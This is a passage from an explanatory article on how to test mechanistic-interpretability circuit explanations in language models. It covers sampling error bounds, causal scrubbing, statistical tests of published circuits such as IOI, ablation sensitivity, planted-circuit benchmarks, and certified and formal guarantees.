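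The next table shows how well the divided model without Δ predicts text. For each loss, the last column gives the share of the original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| What the researchers removed | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| Only Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Δ and random amounts of the unneeded subcomponents | 2.84 | 26.9% |
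| Δ and all the unneeded subcomponents | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore capture most of what the model does at a token, but what they miss took most of the training to learn. Combinations chosen to do damage had a much larger effect. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such a combination and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the division is not robust to a search that long, though they don't think complete robustness would be desirable.

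The subcomponents are fixed, but the way the researchers find them depends on a body of text, part of a large public collection called the Pile. They prefer splits of the weights that need fewer subcomponents on that text, and they add a penalty that depends on how often each subcomponent is needed there. On very different text, the subcomponents and Δ would still add up to the model's weights, but a different split might need fewer subcomponents. The network that predicts which subcomponents are needed also learned from the Pile text, so on an unfamiliar prompt it could discard one that the model depends on.

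## Evidence that would tell the readings apart

A high score on the discovery inputs is compatible with all three readings, whether the circuit consists of heads, features or pieces of weight matrices. Choosing between the readings requires tests whose expected results differ from one reading to another. The table lists six. C is the circuit, K is the class of inputs for which it may be the default route, and a dash means the reading implies no particular result.

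| Test | Instance reading | Default-route reading | Algorithm reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs from the same class | – | For at least a share p of them, C matches the model and the answer depends on C | The model matches the procedure on every one |
| Inputs on which rival rules disagree | – | C still matches the model if the inputs belong to K, whichever rule is right | The model gives the procedure's answer, even if that answer is wrong for the task |
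| Changing a variable that the procedure names | – | – | The output changes as it does in the procedure |
| Removing C and searching again | – | Another circuit may work, but the answer depends on C as long as the rest stays frozen | Any other route that is active on ordinary inputs carries out the same steps |
| Repeating the search and testing transfer | – | C works on new samples from K, even if a new search finds different edges | Circuits may differ between conditions, but the same variables have the same effects |
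| Controls | C does better than random subgraphs | The model depends on C more than on random subgraphs | The procedure fits the trained network better than an untrained one |

The instance reading predicts almost nothing beyond the discovery inputs, so few failed tests would refute it. It could be true even if random subgraphs did as well as C, though it would then not be very informative. A failed test therefore counts against one of the stronger readings. Passing a test supports a stronger reading only for the inputs and interventions that the researchers tried.

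Controls show whether a result could have come out differently. Researchers can use random subgraphs, untrained networks, or a task with a deliberately built-in difference, such as the one on which the small transformers learned both to copy and to recall.

### How far a sample reaches

Suppose a researcher decides in advance what counts as a failure, such as a gap of more than ε between the circuit and the model, and then draws n inputs independently from some distribution. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

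q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. A single failure would raise it to about 1.6%. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, report bounds of this kind for each step of a proposed procedure. For one step they found no mismatch in 80,000 test inputs, which gives a bound of 0.0037%.

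The bound applies only to the distribution the inputs came from, so testing 300 IOI prompts from the original templates doesn't bound the failure rate on prompts with an extra sentence. Even within the distribution, failures can be concentrated in a rare kind of input. If one prompt in a thousand contains an unusual object and the circuit fails on all of these, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none.

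The draws also have to be independent in the respect that matters for the claim. A set of 300 prompts made from fifteen templates has 300 draws of names but only fifteen of sentence structure. Researchers wrote the templates, so they are not a random sample of English sentences. Even if they were, fifteen without a failure would only give an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate.

### Testing each step of a procedure

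An interchange intervention changes one variable and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, does the reverse. It changes everything that should not matter if the hypothesis is right, and checks whether the output stays the same:

1. State which property of the input each part of the network carries.
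2. Take an input. For each part, pick another input at random that has the same value of that part's property.
3. Replace each part's activity with its activity on the input picked for it, and treat the earlier parts that feed it in the same way.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the network's average performance with its ordinary performance.

For example, one hypothesis about the small networks that add three numbers is that they compute (a + b) + c, with a + b in the first hidden unit and c in the second. To test this on the input (1, 2, 3), we can replace the first unit's value with its value on (2, 1, 9), where a + b is also 3, and the second unit's value with its value on (7, 5, 3), where c is also 3. Network P, whose units hold a + b and c, still outputs 3 + 3 = 6. Network Q, whose units hold a and b + c, outputs 2 + 8 = 10, so the hypothesis is wrong for Q.

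A vague hypothesis passes the test easily. If someone claims that every unit carries the entire input, the only permitted replacement is the same input, so nothing changes. A pass is therefore informative only if the hypothesis allowed a good deal of scrambling. The full method also takes a lot of computation because it separates every path from the input to the output, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* notes that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

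Palumbo and colleagues also object that causal scrubbing compares outputs without checking the intermediate values directly. Their own method uses one function to read a step's value from the network's activity and another to write a value back. They check whether the value they read matches the procedure's, and whether the network's answer stays the same when they write in the procedure's value. They run both checks on single steps and on all the steps up to a given point, because small errors can accumulate. If three steps are each wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole procedure could be wrong on 15%.

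They applied this to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true. They found that the first layer stores the clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that are true under certain assignments of true and false to the variables, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists assignments for each neuron, any of which activates it. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the error rates.

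| Description of the neurons | At least one neuron's state is wrong | The network's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The lists preserve the answer better but predict the neurons worse. A researcher who tested only the output would have preferred the lists, even though they describe the intermediate step less accurately. That step distinguishes the algorithm reading from a summary of the answers.

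Palumbo and colleagues also retested the trigonometric procedure for addition modulo 113. It matched the network on every test input, which gave an error bound of 0.03%. But for the middle step, they counted two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on the answer. When they compared the values themselves, rounded to one decimal place, the bound rose to 100%. The evidence is therefore stronger for how the middle step affects the answer than for its exact values, even in this unusually well-understood network.

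### Which published circuits pass

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit scores higher than the model on about half of the inputs. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains are statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
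- Minimality: every edge matters more than an irrelevant one. To find out what removing an irrelevant edge does, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges.

They tested six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the circuit is known. The induction and documentation circuits came from small trained transformers, and the other two came from GPT-2 small.

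| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr: proportion of x's so far | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continue a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A failure on equivalence does not refute the instance reading, because the test measures how often the circuit's logit difference exceeds the model's, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the model's fails, while one that is 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest passes. Passes also need some caution, because the equivalence and independence tests take an ideal circuit as the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not study how often a bad circuit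 would pass.

The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, or about 50% from the greater-than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

They also compared the circuits with random ones, built from random paths through the model. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, presumably because even a circuit that large usually omits something important. This rules out chance as the explanation for their faithfulness, but the search that found the circuits could still have constructed a solution that the full model doesn't use.

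For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the researchers substituted values from corrupted prompts, but not when they substituted zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### How the ablation method changes the score

The same problem affects tests that keep the circuit and remove the rest. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders retested the IOI circuit, which recovers 87% of the model's logit difference by the original method. They varied choices that may seem minor:

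| Choice | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from single prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate the same components at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Test on BABA instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

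Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to the original hypothesis keeps particular edges at particular token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the model's did.

A small example shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are both 3. Both pairs average 3, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average logit difference. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 300% and 60%, which average 180%. In the real data, the middle half of the scores across prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

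Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. Zero ablation removes the information that the answer should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that compute it. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit only needs the parts that determine which name.

None of this contradicts the instance reading, because the intervention is part of that reading's claim. But scores from studies that used different ablations aren't comparable. A claim about how the intact model works is more credible if the circuit scores well under several reasonable ablations.

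### Planted circuits and the assumption of one right answer

If researchers know a circuit in advance, they can check whether a search method finds it. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers for this purpose, trained so that chosen components carry out the steps of a Tracr program. On these models, ACDC identified the circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. ACDC and EAP-IG showed no statistically reliable difference.

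A method that fails in the small *InterpBench* models is unlikely to succeed in a large one. Even if it works in them, it may still fail in a language model, because each *InterpBench* model runs a single algorithm while a language model performs many tasks at once.

The more serious objection is that planting a circuit assumes there is one right answer. Miller and colleagues found that even a compiled model can have two, depending on the ablation. In the Tracr model that calculates the proportion of x's, one edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit needs the edge, but swapping in a value from another input preserves the information, so the edge can be left out. Earlier work had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer for three search methods that swapped in values from other inputs, and all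 three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablations, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

A network may also contain a second working circuit that nobody planted. If a method finds it, the benchmark counts it as an error. The training behind *InterpBench* makes this less likely by preventing components outside the planted circuit from affecting the output. But that also removes the duplicates and backups that make it doubtful that an ordinary model has only one circuit for a task. These benchmarks can therefore measure whether a method finds a circuit when there is only one, but not how often trained models have several. A more informative test would plant two parallel circuits for the same task and check whether a method finds both.

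### What certificates guarantee

Some researchers have tried to prove properties of circuits instead of testing them on samples. Their guarantees differ, but none establishes that a circuit is unique.

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Gross and colleagues developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on one-layer transformers that return the largest of several numbers. Running every input would give the exact accuracy, but there are already 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. A proof can be shorter if the explanation shows that many lists have the same outcome. A poor explanation still gives a valid minimum, but one far below the true accuracy. The closer the minimum is to the true accuracy, the better the explanation, and one account of group multiplication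 did better than its rival on this measure.

Proving a guaranteed accuracy is difficult when a network has many small errors that follow no pattern. If there are 100 of them, each up to 0.1, they may largely cancel, but unless a proof can show that they cancel, it has to allow for a total error of 10. A guaranteed accuracy of 95% also doesn't specify which inputs the network may get wrong.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a search would have given the same result after small changes to the discovery inputs. They delete each input with probability d, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is in the certified circuit if the search includes it in more than a share τ of the runs, allowing for sampling error, and out if the search excludes it that often. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves it out. With 99.9%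 confidence, the decisions it does make stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log d⌋

and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, r is 1. The largest r they report is 59, and by the formula this requires deleting nearly 99% of the inputs in every run.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best certified circuit kept 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for the best ordinary EAP-IG circuit, and both were 100% accurate. Removing unstable edges therefore seems useful. But Anani and colleagues go too far when they write that their circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts". A search that returned the same 100 edges for any inputs would also pass certification. Turning a set of ABBA prompts into BABA prompts also means replacing every prompt, and the guarantee doesn't cover that many replacements unless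 the set is very small.

Formal verification comes closest to covering the inputs themselves. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* combines a network M and a circuit C into one larger network with a shared input. Verification software then tries to prove that

‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every z within a set distance of a given input. A second guarantee keeps the input fixed and covers all the values that the removed components could take on a range of other inputs. On four image datasets, circuits that the researchers had found by ordinary sampling met the first guarantee in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Circuits built with the verifier always met it and were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, instead of less than a second.

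The guarantee covers small changes to a picture, and a slightly changed picture is still a picture. It would be harder to apply to text, because most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. The verifier also can't yet handle large models.

An example from the same paper shows that proving a circuit matches the network on every input does not prove that the circuit is unique. A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, combines the outputs of six components by XOR, and the result is x₂. The first component computes x₂, the second x₁, and the fourth x₁ XOR x₂. The first component alone gives the right output for all four possible inputs, and so do the second and fourth together, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. Both circuits would pass any test of agreement with the network, although they have no component in common.

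### The six tests applied to IOI

Researchers have tried most of these tests on IOI in GPT-2 small, though not on a single version of the circuit.

| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts from the same templates | The circuit does fairly well on average but badly on some prompts | It may be the default route for most prompts, but not for all |
| Prompts on which rival rules disagree | BABA prompts rule out the first-name rule; repeating the correct name counts against the three-step procedure | Neither rule is the model's algorithm for the wider domain |
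| Changing a named variable | Altering the signals about the repeated name shifts the answer, mainly through the name's position | The model uses a variable that the three steps don't mention |
| Removing the circuit and searching again | Backup heads do more once the name movers are gone; other circuits also work alone | The name movers normally lead, but the circuit isn't unique |
| Repeating the search and testing transfer | Prompts with extra names need the same heads but more connections; an ABBA circuit does poorly on BABA | The heads are more stable than the connections |
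| Controls | The circuit beats random subgraphs; a search on an untrained copy of the model is missing | The circuit is not a product of chance |

This evidence supports at most the default-route reading, and only for the main attention heads on prompts like the original ones. On these prompts, GPT-2 small normally answers through the name movers, which the S-inhibition heads steer towards the right name. Claims about the connections between heads have to treat ABBA and BABA prompts separately, because the name movers receive different signals in the two cases.

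Even this claim is less strict than the definition requires, because none of these studies measured p, the share of prompts on which the answer depends on the name movers, and none checked an error bound on each prompt.

### Matching the reading to the use

Someone who wants to edit a behaviour needs the default-route reading to hold for the inputs on which the behaviour should change. The instance reading is too weak, because a circuit that works alone may have little influence on the intact model. They also have to look for backup components that may restore the behaviour, and test other inputs for side effects. They can suppress the behaviour without knowing the algorithm behind it. But to redirect it, as when researchers made a model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", they need evidence about the variable they are changing, at least for those inputs.

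A random sample of the model's answers is enough to predict its behaviour on unseen inputs of the same kind without a circuit, and the 3/n bound applies directly to that sample. A circuit explanation is more useful for predicting behaviour on a different kind of input, but that requires the algorithm reading to hold over a domain that includes both kinds.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take useful criteria from the philosophy of science. They distinguish accuracy, how well an explanation fits the data used to build it, from fruitfulness, how well it predicts later data. In their assessment, circuit researchers focus much more on accuracy than on fruitfulness. Researchers also do little to unify their results, because they usually explain each task separately even when the circuits share components.

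Another of their criteria is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. For an explanation E, they define this as a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. No small change should improve the balance between fit and simplicity. The IOI circuit fails this test if about a fifth of its edges can go without loss. The criterion also helps with a procedure that someone has repaired by adding exceptions. We could add a clause to the three-step procedure for prompts that mention Mary twice and another for prompts that mention her three times. Each clause would improve the fit, but it would also add complexity, and it would tell us nothing about the next kind of prompt. A single rule that covered all these prompts would score better and would be a safer basis for prediction.

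The most demanding use of a circuit explanation is to claim that a behaviour cannot occur. The default-route reading cannot support this claim, because it allows exceptions on a share 1 − p of inputs, and the behaviour could occur on those. The algorithm reading can support it if the procedure's margin is larger than the model's greatest deviation from the procedure. Suppose the procedure gives the right name a lead of at least 2 on every input in the domain, and the model's lead is always within 0.5 of the procedure's. The model's lead is then at least 1.5, so it never prefers the wrong name on that domain, whatever routes it uses internally.

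Sampling can't establish the "every" and "always" in that argument. A failure rate just below 1% still allows almost 10,000 failures in a million uses, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million independent tests without a failure. A bound for random inputs also offers little protection against someone who deliberately chooses inputs to cause the behaviour. A proof about the model's outputs would be enough, with or without a circuit, but the methods that give such proofs work only on small networks. Currently, a circuit explanation of a large language model can't support the claim that a behaviour cannot occur.
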